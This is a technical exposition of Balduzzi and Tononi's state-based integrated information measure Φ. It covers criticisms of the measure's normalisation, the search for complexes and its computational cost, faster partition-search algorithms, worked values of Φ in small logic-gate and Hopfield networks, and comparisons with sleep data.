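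A network can have zero Φ even when its parts are connected. Griffith's examples include two AND gates that each take input from both themselves and the other gate. When both are firing, we can tell from each gate's output that the gate itself was firing before, whatever the other one did. The product of the parts' repertoires then equals the whole's, so Φ is zero. Balduzzi and Tononi's statement that Φ is zero "if and only if" the system decomposes into independent parts therefore has to be read as a claim about a particular state, not about the wiring.

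### Objections to the normalisation

Normalisation has drawn more criticism than any other step of the definition. The normalised values determine the MIP, but Φ is the MIP's unnormalised value. When two partitions have nearly equal normalised values but very different unnormalised ones, a tiny change in the network can switch the MIP from one to the other and make Φ jump.

The three AND gates do this in state 111. With perfect gates, the partitions that cut off one gate tie with the undivided network, and Φ is 1 bit. If each gate instead gives the wrong output one time in a hundred, the effective information of the undivided network falls slightly, from 3 bits to 2.995, and its normalised value falls from 1 to 0.998. The lowest effective information across any bipartition rises from 1 bit to 1.05, because the parts' current states no longer fully determine their own past states. This breaks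 the tie, so the undivided network becomes the MIP and Φ is 2.995 bits. Φ stays close to 3 bits at any smaller error rate above zero, but is 1 bit when the error rate is exactly zero.

So a slight loss of reliability in the gates triples Φ. If Φ measures the amount of consciousness, a change in the gates' behaviour too small to notice would also triple the amount of consciousness.

The special rule for the undivided network causes this particular jump, but Barrett and Seth found a similar problem in their own measure, which uses only bipartitions, averages over states and works on recorded data. They tested it on networks including a ring of eight elements with reciprocal connections and a few added shortcuts. For that network, the true minimum partition had a normalised value of 0.0213, and an uneven alternative had 0.0218. Their unnormalised values were 0.1266 and 0.0966 respectively (in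 natural-logarithm units). A difference of about 2% in the normalised values therefore decided between two results that differed by almost a quarter.

Barrett and Seth simulated the network ten times, with 3,000 data points in each run. Six runs gave a value near the true one and four gave a value near the alternative. With 10,000 data points, only four of ten runs gave a value near the true one. More data should eventually produce the true value consistently, but the normalised values are so close that this may take a great deal of data. Most of their other networks gave stable values. They conclude that the normalisation makes it hard to give any measured value of Φ a physical meaning.

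In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Aaronson constructs a case in which weakening a network's integration seems to raise Φ. The network has n elements that can each take p values, where p is a prime larger than n. At each step, the network multiplies its state by a matrix chosen so that every group of outputs depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. To compute a simplified Φ, Aaronson fixes the inputs from one part, randomises those from the other, and measures the entropy of the fixed part's outputs. He then swaps the parts, repeats the procedure and adds the two results. For a bipartition whose smaller part has k elements, the total is 2k log₂ p bits. Dividing by k gives the same value, 2 log₂ p, for every bipartition.

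Aaronson could find no rule for ties and called Φ undefined in this case. The tie-break in the 2008 paper would select a partition that cuts off one element, which gives 2 log₂ p bits. Aaronson then kept only the first half of the matrix's rows and used each twice, so half the outputs duplicate the other half. This lowers the dependence between the two halves of the network and makes an even split the only minimum. Φ becomes (n/2) log₂ p bits, so for 100 elements it rises from 2 log₂ p to 50 log₂ p bits, although the network now integrates less.

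This reversal disappears under the full 2008 definition. In the original network each state has exactly one possible cause, so the undivided network generates n log₂ p bits. Every element takes input from every other, so cutting any connections adds enough noise to leave the parts with no information about their past. All partitions then give the same number of bits as the undivided network, but their smaller divisors produce larger normalised values, so the undivided network is the MIP. Φ is n log₂ p for the original matrix and half of that for the modified one. Aaronson's example is therefore a good objection to normalising over bipartitions alone. The AND gates are better evidence against the 2008 definition, because their jump follows from its exact rules.

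It isn't clear what to do instead. Leaving out the normalisation brings back the bias towards cutting off single elements, and Tegmark writes that a plain minimum over all bipartitions "makes no sense" for this reason. Reporting the normalised value would remove the jumps, since the smallest of several smoothly changing numbers also changes smoothly. For the gates in state 111, the normalised value would fall from 1 to 0.998. But this value is a ratio, and Φ is supposed to be an amount of information.

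Other divisors are possible, and Oizumi and colleagues doubt that there is a theoretical basis for choosing the best one. They also note that the existing divisor can fail for continuous variables, whose entropy may be negative. For example, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 has an entropy of −1 bit, and dividing by a negative number would reverse the order of the partitions. In *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018) object that the divisor is meant only for choosing the partition but also affects the value and interpretation of Φ. They credit the theory's 2014 definition with removing the problem.

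## Finding the integrated groups, and the cost of the search

Calculating Φ requires choosing a group of elements, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones belong together. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore calculate Φ for every possible group and compare the results. A group is a complex if its Φ is above zero and no larger group with a higher Φ contains it. A main complex is a complex whose subgroups all have lower Φ. In their view, only a complex is a single entity, so Φ is meaningful only for complexes.

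Because noise replaces all signals from outside a group, two groups with the same internal wiring can have different values of Φ. Two parity gates connected to each other are an example. A parity gate fires when it receives an odd number of spikes, so with no other inputs each gate copies its partner, and Φ is 2 bits. If one gate also receives a signal from outside, its output depends partly on noise and carries no information about its partner's past, so Φ falls to 1 bit.

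### Three gates and their copies

In one example, Balduzzi and Tononi add three elements to the three AND gates. D copies A, E copies B and F copies C, all with a delay of one step. Suppose the gates have just gone from 110 to 001. The copies then hold 110, the gates' previous state.

The six elements together generate 3 bits of effective information. Their state implies that the gates were in 110 but nothing about the copies' past, because the copies don't influence anything. The state of the gates alone also implies 110. The state of the copies alone implies nothing, since all their inputs come from the gates, and noise replaces those inputs when the copies are considered separately. Separating the gates from the copies therefore loses no information, and Φ for the whole network is zero. Φ for the gates alone is 3 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi compare the copies to the photodiodes of a camera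 that takes a snapshot of the gates.

The gate C and its copy F also form a small integrated group, with a Φ of 1 bit. F is silent, so C must have been silent one step earlier, and neither element could supply this information alone.

The network has 63 groups, counting single elements. With independent noise and the full search over partitions, 11 of them have a Φ above zero:

| Group | Φ (bits) | Status |
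|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | Main complex |
| A, D | 1 | Main complex |
| B, E | 1 | Main complex |
| C, F | 1 | Main complex |
| A, C, F | 0.58 | Complex |
| B, C, F | 0.58 | Complex |
| A, B, D | 0.08 | Complex |
| A, B, E | 0.08 | Complex |
| A, C | 1.08 | Not a complex |
| B, C | 1.08 | Not a complex |
| A, B | 0.16 | Not a complex |

The definition gives some odd results. A and C have a Φ of 1.08 bits but are not a complex, because they belong to the group of three gates, which has a higher Φ. Adding F lowers Φ to 0.58 bits, yet A, C and F form a complex, because every larger group that contains them has a Φ of zero. It is hard to see why A, C and F should count as an entity when A and C do not. The stricter definition of a main complex excludes such groups.

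Even so, four main complexes remain, and each gate belongs to two of them. Gamez notes in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?* that the 2008 algorithm can find several main complexes in a system, whereas Tononi and Sporns's 2003 algorithm finds only one.

The table also shows why the calculation has to cover every group. A and B have a Φ of 0.16 bits. Adding C raises it to 3 bits, and then adding D lowers it to zero. A low value for a small group doesn't rule out a high value for a larger one, or the reverse, so a search that dropped unpromising groups early could miss the main complex.

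### Elements at the lowest level

Before the search can start, someone has to choose the elements, and a careless choice can produce almost any value of Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi describe two units that each have 2ⁿ possible outputs, with the lower unit copying the upper one. The lower unit's state specifies exactly what the upper unit's state was, so Φ is n bits. Two units would therefore seem to be enough to build a system with any desired Φ.

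But a simple way to build these units is to put n binary elements in each and have every element in the lower unit copy the one above it. At the level of the elements, the system consists of n separate couples, each with a Φ of 1 bit. Nothing connects the couples, so the whole has a Φ of zero, and the two large units exist only in the higher-level description.

Connecting the elements within each unit only partly solves the problem. It makes each unit more of a whole, but the added connections also restrict the states the unit can have come from, which reduces the effective information between the two units.

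Another example uses only binary elements. One element receives input from eight others and fires only if all eight were firing. When it fires, it specifies the previous state of all eight, so Φ is 8 bits, and more inputs would raise it. But a device that combines many inputs at one point and in one instant may be impossible to build. If we use a tree of two-input AND gates instead, half of the inputs reach the top gate through a single connection. Cutting that connection loses 1 bit, so Φ is 1 bit regardless of the number of inputs.

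Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that the analysis must work up from elementary components. This is reasonable for circuits made of logic gates, but it leaves open which components of a brain are elementary. They postpone the question of when an element counts as indivisible. According to Gamez, Tononi suggested in 2010 calculating Φ at every level of description and using the level where it is highest. For the two copying units, this rule would select the description with n bits, which the 2008 paper rejects as incorrect.

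The choice of level also affects how much computation the search takes. With n = 10, the coarse description has two elements and one bipartition, while the detailed description has 20 elements and about 1.7 billion bipartitions over all groups.

### The full algorithm

The algorithm needs the rule of every element and the current state of the network. For a network of binary elements it consists of the following steps:

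1. List every group of elements.
2. For each group, calculate the a posteriori repertoire, with independent noise on every connection from outside the group, and the effective information.
3. For each partition of the group, calculate the effective information across it from the repertoires of the parts.
4. Normalise these values, together with that of the undivided group, and select the minimum information partition. Its unnormalised value is the group's Φ.
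5. When every group has a Φ, discard those with a Φ of zero and those inside a larger group with a higher Φ. The remaining groups are the complexes.
6. Mark a complex as a main complex if all its subgroups have lower Φ.

A program can save some work in step 3 by calculating each group's repertoire only once. The repertoire is the same whether the group stands alone or is part of a larger group, because noise replaces everything outside it in both cases. The program must then keep the repertoires in memory, and they contain about 3ⁿ probabilities in total, or 3.5 billion for 20 elements.

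### Counting the partitions

The number of bipartitions over all groups has a simple formula. Each element can go into one part, into the other part, or stay outside the group, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. We have to remove the arrangements in which a part is empty, and then halve the result because swapping the two parts makes no difference:

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / 2

If the search includes partitions into any number of parts, the count is roughly the Bell number B(n+1), where B(n) is the number of ways to divide a set of n elements into parts. The index is n+1 because one can add an imaginary extra element to the set and treat whatever shares a part with it as lying outside the group.

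| Elements | Groups | Bipartitions | All partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | 63 | 301 | 876 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 261,625 | 28 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.7 billion | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Researchers usually call this growth factorial, which slightly overstates how fast the number of partitions grows. Bell numbers grow faster than any exponential function but more slowly than factorials, and 20 factorial is about 5,000 times the last figure in the table. If the search covers only bipartitions, the count grows exponentially, roughly tripling with each additional element.

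The computing time depends on the size of each relative entropy calculation as well as the number of partitions. For a group of k elements, each relative entropy is a sum over up to 2ᵏ previous states. Over all groups and bipartitions, this comes to about 5ⁿ/2 terms, or 48 trillion for 20 elements. A computer that handled a billion terms per second would need 13 hours for a single state of the network, and more than 5,000 years if it searched all partitions. Each additional element multiplies the work for bipartitions by about five, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only four more elements in the same time.

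Balduzzi and Tononi also searched for architectures with especially high Φ. This requires repeating the calculation for many candidate networks, which took so much computation that they could consider only networks of a few elements.

### The algorithm in SpikeStream

SpikeStream, a program by Gamez for simulating and analysing neural networks, includes a "State-based Phi Analyzer" that runs the 2008 algorithm on weightless neurons. The user loads a network and a record of its firing patterns and selects one or more time steps, and the analyser lists the complexes for each. It runs each time step in a separate thread, so extra processor cores speed up the analysis of a long record but not of a single state.

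Two settings shorten the calculation or its output. One skips every group that contains a neuron with no connection to the rest of the group. This is safe because cutting off such a neuron loses no information, so the group's Φ is zero. In the network with three gates and three copies, this setting would leave 23 of the 63 groups to analyse.

The other setting hides complexes below a minimum Φ, which is 1 bit by default. According to the manual, many networks have large numbers of "meaningless complexes" with low values. For the six elements, the default would keep the four main complexes and hide the other four. But a fixed threshold can also hide a network's only complex. Three silent AND gates with a 10% error rate generate 0.64 bits of effective information, and Φ can't exceed this, so the program would report no complexes.

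The manual graphs measured and predicted run times for networks of increasing size, and warns that large networks take an extremely long time. Each run analysed one random firing pattern on a single-core 3.2 GHz Pentium IV. The test networks had five random connections per neuron and truth tables with five entries, which made the test demanding. A neuron with five inputs can receive 32 patterns, so if it requires an exact match, at least 27 of them produce a random output. Many previous states then remain possible, and few terms drop out of the sums.

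In *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, Gamez puts the practical limit at about 20 elements. By comparison, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, can have about 300 electrodes, and researchers have recorded 100,000 neurons at once in zebrafish larvae. Gamez presents liveliness, which uses the causal relationships between neurons, as a way round this limit.

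### Faster searches for the minimum partition

For some other measures, there are much faster ways to find the minimum partition. In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, Hidaka and Oizumi (2017) use the mutual information between two parts, or how much can be learned about the state of one part from the state of the other. A group of N elements has 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 bipartitions, but their method finds the minimum partition with a number of evaluations that grows only as N³.

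The method works because mutual information is submodular. A function f that gives a number to each set of elements is submodular if, for any two sets S and T,

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

Equivalently, adding an element to a small set increases f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy has this property. The more variables one already knows, the less uncertainty a new one can add, because the known variables may already reveal something about it. Mutual information has the property because entropy does.

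Queyranne's algorithm, which Hidaka and Oizumi apply, orders the elements so that, of all the bipartitions that separate the last two elements, t and u, the one that cuts off u alone loses the least information. The best bipartition overall must therefore either be this one or keep t and u together. The algorithm records the cut, merges t and u into a single element, and repeats the process. After N − 1 rounds, the best of the N − 1 recorded cuts is the minimum partition.

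Hidaka and Oizumi found that their results matched those of exhaustive searches for up to 16 elements. For 40 elements, their search took one second, and they estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. Their largest search, with 1,000 elements, took 9,738 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. The method also extends to partitions into k parts, but the number of evaluations then grows as N³⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, which is on the order of a trillion for three parts and 100 elements.

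They also tested whether the minimum partition reflects a network's structure. They simulated a chain of 30 nonlinear oscillators, each influencing its neighbours, and varied the strength of the connection between oscillators 20 and 21. When it was weak, the search usually cut the chain there, but did so less often as the connection grew stronger.

### Measures without a guarantee

Mutual information ignores the direction of time, and most later measures of integration are not submodular. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) tried Queyranne's algorithm on two of these non-submodular measures, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information. Geometric integrated information covers only the influences between the parts over time, while stochastic interaction, which Barrett and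 Seth proposed as a practical measure, also covers dependence between the parts' present states.

Kitazono and colleagues first generated 100 random networks of 14 elements for each setting and compared the algorithm's choice with an exhaustive search. For stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the minimum partition every time. For geometric integrated information, it found it in all the networks with uniformly random connections and in 97% of those made of two separate blocks. They had expected the algorithm to do better with stochastic interaction, which lies between geometric integrated information and mutual information for any partition and so should behave more like a submodular measure.

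They consider the few errors harmless for estimating the amount of integration, because the partitions the algorithm chose ranked second or third among more than 8,000. But in these networks the correct partition separates the two blocks and has a value of zero, whereas the algorithm cut off a single element. It therefore reported some integration in a network whose halves have no influence on each other. The error was small, about a tenth of the average value over all partitions, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether the network is one system or two.

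Exhaustive search is impossible for larger networks, so Kitazono and colleagues compared Queyranne's algorithm with a random search that favours partitions with low values. Several copies of the random search run in parallel and exchange positions, which helps them avoid getting stuck at local minima. The two methods agreed in every test, with 50 elements for stochastic interaction and 20 for the geometric measure. The methods are so different that they are unlikely to produce the same error each time, though their agreement doesn't prove that both were right.

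The algorithm also worked on recordings from electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain. For 100 random selections of 14 electrodes, it found the minimum partition every time for both measures. The test on all 64 channels covered only stochastic interaction, and the algorithm agreed with the random search in each of 15 one-minute segments. It used 87,423 evaluations, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible bipartitions.

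| Measure | Guaranteed to find the minimum | Growth of run time | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | about N^3.2 | 1,000 elements |
| Stochastic interaction | No | about N^3.1 | 64 channels |
| Geometric integrated information | No | about N^4.8 | 60 elements or fewer |

Kitazono and colleagues timed networks of up to 60 elements. Based on the curves they fitted, searching 100 elements would take about 197 seconds for stochastic interaction and a little over two days for the geometric measure. They expect the algorithm to become impractical well above 100 elements. Code for these searches is publicly available in the *Practical PHI Toolbox* for MATLAB.

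Kitazono and colleagues describe a different approach, which Toker and Sommer use for geometric integrated information. It first uses spectral clustering, which groups elements by the correlations between them, to produce a short list of candidate partitions. It then calculates the measure only for these candidates and chooses the best. This reduces the number of evaluations, but the list may omit the best partition because correlations can differ considerably from the measure itself. Hidaka and Oizumi class the method as approximate.

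### Why state-based Φ stays expensive

Both papers on Queyranne's algorithm use probabilities from observed or simulated activity. Kitazono and colleagues explicitly leave out measures that impose states on a system, because they want methods that work on recordings.

State-based Φ is not submodular, and the three AND gates in state 001 are a counterexample. Let f(S) be the effective information across the partition that separates S from the other gates. Cutting off either A or B alone gives 1.58 bits, so f({A}) + f({B}) is about 3.17 bits. Separating A and B together from C gives 4.17 bits, and the empty set gives zero. Submodularity would require f({A}) + f({B}) to be at least as large as f({A, B}) + f(∅), but it is one bit smaller.

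Normalisation is a further obstacle because, according to Kitazono and colleagues, the divisor from the 2008 paper destroys submodularity even for mutual information. They also point out that without normalisation the minimum is always a bipartition, because dividing a system further only increases the loss. This rule depends on the measure too, since for the gates in state 001, separating all three loses 3 bits, less than the 4.17 bits lost by cutting off C alone.

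Queyranne's algorithm might still work on state-based Φ. It worked well on two other measures that are not submodular, and someone could test it on small networks where the right answer is known. But even with a perfect search for the minimum partition, most of the computation would remain. Hidaka and Oizumi, and Kitazono and colleagues in their simulations, assume normally distributed data, so each evaluation takes only a few operations on a covariance matrix. Each evaluation of state-based Φ is instead a sum over possible states, and 50 binary elements have about 10¹⁵ possible states.

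The calculation also has to be repeated for every group. Even if an ideal method could find each group's minimum partition with one evaluation, the total would be about 3ⁿ terms, compared with 5ⁿ/2 for a search through all bipartitions. The computing now needed for 20 elements would then be enough for 28.

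## Values of state-based Φ in small networks

Balduzzi and Tononi tested their measure on small networks, varying the activity, the wiring and the noise. Unless they say otherwise, they searched only bipartitions, so the value for a single state may be too low or too high.

### Activity

The simplest test is to compare different states of the same network. Balduzzi and Tononi did this for four networks with two-way connections, in which an element fires if it receives two or more spikes. They averaged Φ over all reachable states with the same number of firing elements. Φ was low when no elements fired, highest when an intermediate number fired, and zero when all of them fired. In more densely connected networks, Φ peaked at higher firing rates.

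Φ is low when every element is silent because, as with the three AND gates, a silent element excludes few pasts. Φ can be zero when every element fires, even though a firing element excludes more pasts, because the parts may already exclude every past that the whole excludes. An example is a ring of four AND gates, each with inputs from its two neighbours, cut into two neighbouring pairs. If all four gates are firing, each gate's output implies that its partner was firing, whatever noise arrives from outside the pair. The two pairs together then specify the entire past, so Φ is zero. For the three AND gates in state 111, Φ was 1 bit only because splitting three gates leaves one without a partner.

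Φ does not always peak at intermediate activity, though. In the same ring, Φ falls as activity rises, from 0.50 bits when the ring is silent to 0.25 bits when two opposite gates fire. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, which uses the theory's 2014 definition, reports no correlation between activity and Φ for three model neurons that add up their inputs over time. Some complicated firing patterns had low values, and some trivial ones had fairly high values. The strongest connections did give a Φ of zero. Two of the neurons then fired at every step or every second step, and the third had no effect on the others.

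Balduzzi and Tononi then changed the rules of an eight-element network so that it could not settle. An element with fewer than two incoming spikes now fires anyway with a probability of 0.15. With two or more it fires for certain, unless more than half the elements have just been active, in which case they all go silent. Activity stays low until three or so elements happen to fire together, then spreads to nearly all of them and shuts down. Over 120 time steps, Φ peaked when a few elements were firing and fell almost to zero at both ends of the cycle, so the network could not sustain a high value. (The shut-down rule looks back two steps, which conflicts with the assumption that elements have no memory.)

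### Same activity, different wiring

Four elements can count in binary from 0 to 15 and start again. In one version, the elements interact so that the lowest one flips at every step and each of the others flips if all the elements below it were firing at the previous step. Balduzzi and Tononi found that Φ for this network is either 4 bits or 0.19 bits, depending on the state. They included the undivided network in the search for this example.

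Each state of the counter has exactly one possible cause, so effective information is always 4 bits, and differences in Φ come from how much of this the parts specify on their own. The three lower elements receive nothing from the top one, so they specify their own past completely. The top element flips only if all three were firing. When noise replaces their signals, it flips with probability 1/8, so its current state gives a probability of 7/8 that it has not changed. In 14 of the 16 states it has not changed, and cutting it off loses only log₂ (8/7), or 0.19 bits.

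In the other two states, where the count has just reached 8 or returned to 0, the top element has flipped. The same cut loses log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The undivided network has a lower normalised value (4 bits divided by 4), so it becomes the MIP and Φ is 4 bits. As the count goes from 7 to 8 to 9, Φ rises from 0.19 bits to 4 bits and then falls back, although the circuit follows the same rules throughout.

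In another version, the four elements have no connections, and each plays back its part of the sequence from memory. The lowest alternates between 0 and 1, the next produces two 0s followed by two 1s, and the top one produces eight 0s followed by eight 1s. Φ is zero in every state. Recordings of the two versions would be identical, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a version of this contrast for input and output. They use a later definition of Φ to compare a feedforward chain with a recurrent network (one with feedback loops) of four noisy parity units. Both give the same responses to the same inputs after a fixed delay, but Φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of trials that set the input and read the output can tell them apart. Unlike in the replay example,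 the inner units behave differently, and recording one of them gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart of this kind for any chosen delay.

Balduzzi and Tononi also scrambled the order in which the interacting elements pass through their 16 states. The network still visits every state once per cycle, so its activity looks much the same, but Φ is now 4 bits in every state. In ordinary counting, the lower digits never depend on the higher ones, so cutting off the top element usually loses little information. The scrambled order has no such regularity, so it needs denser wiring and more complicated rules, and no partition comes close to reproducing the whole. Balduzzi and Tononi suggest that Φ should be related to algorithmic complexity, meaning how long a description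 the system's interactions require. The ordinary counter is a reason for caution, because it has a short description but still reaches 4 bits in two of its states.

### Architecture

The next group of examples varies the wiring.

| Network | Φ (bits) |
|---|---|
| Eight AND gates with optimised wiring, one state | 3.75 |
| 3 × 3 grid of AND gates | at most 2.3 |
| Weakly linked modules, all silent | 0.7 (1.2 for each module) |
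| Parity network, every element connected to every element | 1 |
| Majority network, four elements, all firing | 0.79 |
| n × n lattice of XOR gates | n |
| Feedforward tree | 0.3 if silent, 1 if all firing |

Balduzzi and Tononi obtained the highest of the fixed values, 3.75 bits, by searching for the wiring that gives eight AND gates the highest Φ in a single state. Each gate has two inputs, apart from two source elements that have none. The resulting network is irregular, with several feedback loops, and no two gates have the same inputs. Its Φ in that state exceeds the maximum Φ of a regular grid with one more gate. Because the search optimised only one state, this value may be a poor guide to the network's Φ as it runs.

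They conclude that high Φ requires elements to be both specialised and integrated. Their modular network lacks integration because each module has only sparse links to its neighbours. The network has four modules according to the main text, but three modules of four elements each according to the figure caption. An element fires if it receives two or more spikes. When all elements are silent, each module has a Φ of 1.2 bits, but the whole network has only 0.7 bits because cutting the sparse links loses little information. The whole still counts as a complex, since no larger group contains it, but the modules are the main complexes.

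Homogeneous networks are at the other extreme. Every element receives input from all elements, including itself, and applies the same rule. If the rule is deterministic, all elements will be in the same state at the next step, so the network can only be completely silent or completely active. Its state therefore conveys at most 1 bit on average. Balduzzi and Tononi prove that the expected Φ of homogeneous networks is at most 1 bit.

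The parity network reaches this limit at any size. Each of its n elements fires if an odd number of elements were firing. Half of the 2ⁿ previous states have an odd number, so if all elements are firing now, 2ⁿ⁻¹ causes remain, and effective information is n − (n − 1) = 1 bit. The same holds if all are silent. Now cut the network in any way. Every element loses at least one input to noise, and a single random input makes an odd count as likely as an even one, whatever the other inputs are. The parts therefore specify nothing about their past, and every partition loses the same 1 bit. The undivided network has the largest divisor, so it is the MIP, and Φ is 1 bit. Adding elements changes nothing. (Liveliness behaves very differently in this network.)

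In the majority network, each of the four elements fires if at least three of the four were firing one step earlier. When all are firing, the previous state was equally likely to be any of the four states with three elements firing or the one with all four firing. If the network is cut into two parts of two elements, each part gives a probability of 9/11 that both its elements were firing, and 1/11 to each of the two states in which only one was. The parts come much closer to specifying the past than in the parity network, and the relative entropy is 0.79 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi published weights of 0.8, 0.09 and 0.09 for each part, so they must have used independent noise, since shared noise would give 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

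Lattices avoid the limit on homogeneous networks because each gate has its own set of neighbours. Consider an n × n lattice of XOR gates, each of which fires if an odd number of its neighbours above, below, left and right were firing. Given the lattice's current state, the previous states of the top row determine all the rest. Each gate in the top row depends only on its left and right neighbours and the gate below, so its current output reveals the previous state of the gate below. The second row then determines the third, and so on. In a square lattice, the outputs of the bottom row add no constraint, so the current state leaves n bits of the past open, namely the previous states of the top row.

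A cut through the middle replaces one input of each gate along the cut with noise, so the outputs of those gates carry no information. Repeating the reasoning from the outer edge of each half again leaves one row undetermined in that half. The two halves together leave 2n bits undetermined, compared with n for the whole lattice. All the remaining pasts are equally likely, so the cut loses n bits. A straight cut anywhere else also loses n bits, but the middle cut has the largest divisor. Φ is therefore n bits in every state the lattice can enter.

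Φ has no upper limit in a lattice, but it grows slowly because only the gates along the cut contribute to it. A lattice of a million XOR gates has a Φ of 1,000 bits. Critics have used such lattices to argue against the idea that Φ measures consciousness. Balduzzi and Tononi found roughly the same growth for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. They suggest that long-range connections could raise Φ, because the interior of each part would then interact with the other part. The cortex has dense local connections and sparser distant ones.

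The feedforward tree resembles simple pattern-recognition networks whose layers converge on one top element. Balduzzi and Tononi place the minimum cut between this element and its inputs. The published values match those for the tree of two-input AND gates described earlier. If every gate and input in that tree is firing, cutting one of the top gate's two branches loses 1 bit, whatever the tree's size. If everything is silent, the top gate's inputs could have been in any of three states, and the same cut loses only 1/3 of a bit.

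The bottom layer can specify much more information about the sensory inputs below it. The paper gives 1.6 bits when the layer is firing and 8 bits when it is silent, but for AND gates these figures must be the wrong way round. Neither figure affects Φ, which depends on the weakest link in the network. Adding a second top element that duplicates the first lowers Φ to zero, because cutting off the duplicate loses no information. If the second element responds to something different, Φ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 bits.

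Griffith objects that the measure gives high values to the wrong networks. In one of his examples, SHIFT, every element just copies one other element, yet the network's lowest Φ is 2 bits, well above the highest values of three networks in which every element depends on all the others. Similarly, in a ring of four copying elements, any cut severs at least two connections, each carrying 1 bit, so Φ is 2 bits in every state. Elements that pass bits around a ring are hardly working together, so a high Φ does not imply much cooperation in the ordinary sense. This holds even if, as one could reply to Griffith, the elements are specialised because each copies a different neighbour, and networks in which everything depends on everything are close to homogeneous.

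### Noise and stored patterns

A Hopfield network is a probabilistic network that stores patterns. From almost any starting state, it tends to settle into one of a few stable firing patterns called attractors. Balduzzi and Tononi built one with eight elements and six attractors: 00001111, 00110011, 01010101 and their mirror images. A parameter called temperature sets how random the elements are. The network settles quickly at a temperature of 0.45, even when it starts from 11111111.

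Φ fell as the temperature rose from 0.05 to 2, because noise leaves more possible causes for each state. The integrated groups also became smaller. In one state the main complex shrank from all eight elements to six, and in another the network broke up into pairs. These pairs result from the choice of attractors. In all six attractors, the first and last elements have opposite outputs, as do the second and seventh, the third and sixth, and the fourth and fifth, so the connections within these pairs are stronger than those between them.

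The pairs also explain which states have high Φ. In 16 states, every pair has opposite outputs, which is its preferred condition. Six of these are the attractors, which have the lowest Φ of all 256 states. In an attractor, all elements support the current pattern, so each part can already exclude most pasts, and the connections between parts add little. Eight more states differ from an attractor by one flipped pair and have nearly as low Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi call the remaining two, 01101001 and 10010110, tense states. Their combination of pairs is as far as possible from any attractor. Φ is high in these states because the parts indicate a different past than the whole network does.

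Conflict alone does not make Φ high. In another 16 states, including 11111111, both elements of every pair have the same output. The network is very unlikely to enter these states, but Φ is about as low as in the states next to an attractor. The conflict is within the pairs, so the network isn't integrated as a single unit.

A Hopfield network cannot sustain a high Φ because it soon returns to an attractor, where Φ is around 0.3 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find wiring that sustains high values. The algorithm searched networks with about half of all possible connections at a temperature of 0.35, and scored each by its Φ in about ten of the firing patterns from a run. Over 800 steps, the winning network visited 109 of its 256 possible states without getting stuck. Its Φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits, and was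 above 0.7 bits 90% of the time and above 1.1 bits 70% of the time.

Many of the connections in this network work against each other, which keeps it out of stable patterns. Balduzzi and Tononi infer from this that systems that switch rapidly between temporary patterns may have high Φ. That is plausible, but the algorithm selected for Φ directly, so the example shows only that a network of this kind can have high Φ. Under later definitions, noise does not always lower Φ. In *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, random spikes to one neuron lowered Φ more often than they raised it, but the largest increase was 420%.

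### Comparisons with the brain

Balduzzi and Tononi compare their bistable network with early sleep, their fully active networks with epileptic seizures, and their modular network with the cerebellum. All three comparisons fit the theory, but the facts about sleep, seizures and the cerebellum had already motivated it. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that the theory accommodates the fact that people can lose the cerebellum without losing consciousness, which is weaker support than predicting something new. The same applies to sleep and seizures.

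Sleep is the most convincing of the three. In deep sleep, cortical neurons do alternate between firing and falling silent together, about once a second. A magnetic pulse to the waking brain sets off a complex response across many areas, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response is local and stereotyped. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) gives the silent periods as a likely explanation for this loss of complexity.

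In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) used recordings from 19 mice and 11 rats to look for the predicted fall in Φ. NREM sleep is sleep without rapid eye movements, in which dreams are less common. Onoda sorted the recorded neurons into four groups, counted a group as firing if any of its neurons fired within a short time window, and calculated Φ using the theory's 2023 definition. In the visual cortex of the mice, Φ was lower in NREM sleep than in waking, and within NREM sleep it was much lower in the silent periods.

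Neurons also fire less in NREM sleep, and when Onoda deleted spikes at random to equalise the firing rates, Φ in the mice no longer differed significantly between waking and NREM sleep. After this correction, Φ was significantly lower in REM sleep than in waking, which is unexpected if Φ tracks consciousness, because vivid dreams are common in REM sleep. In the frontal cortex of the rats, Φ was still lower in NREM sleep after the correction, and the difference was clearer from REM sleep than from waking. This held for windows of about 260 milliseconds, but for windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in waking. The silent periods do seem to lower Φ, as in the eight-element simulation, but the comparison between sleep and waking depends on the brain area, the time window and the firing rate.

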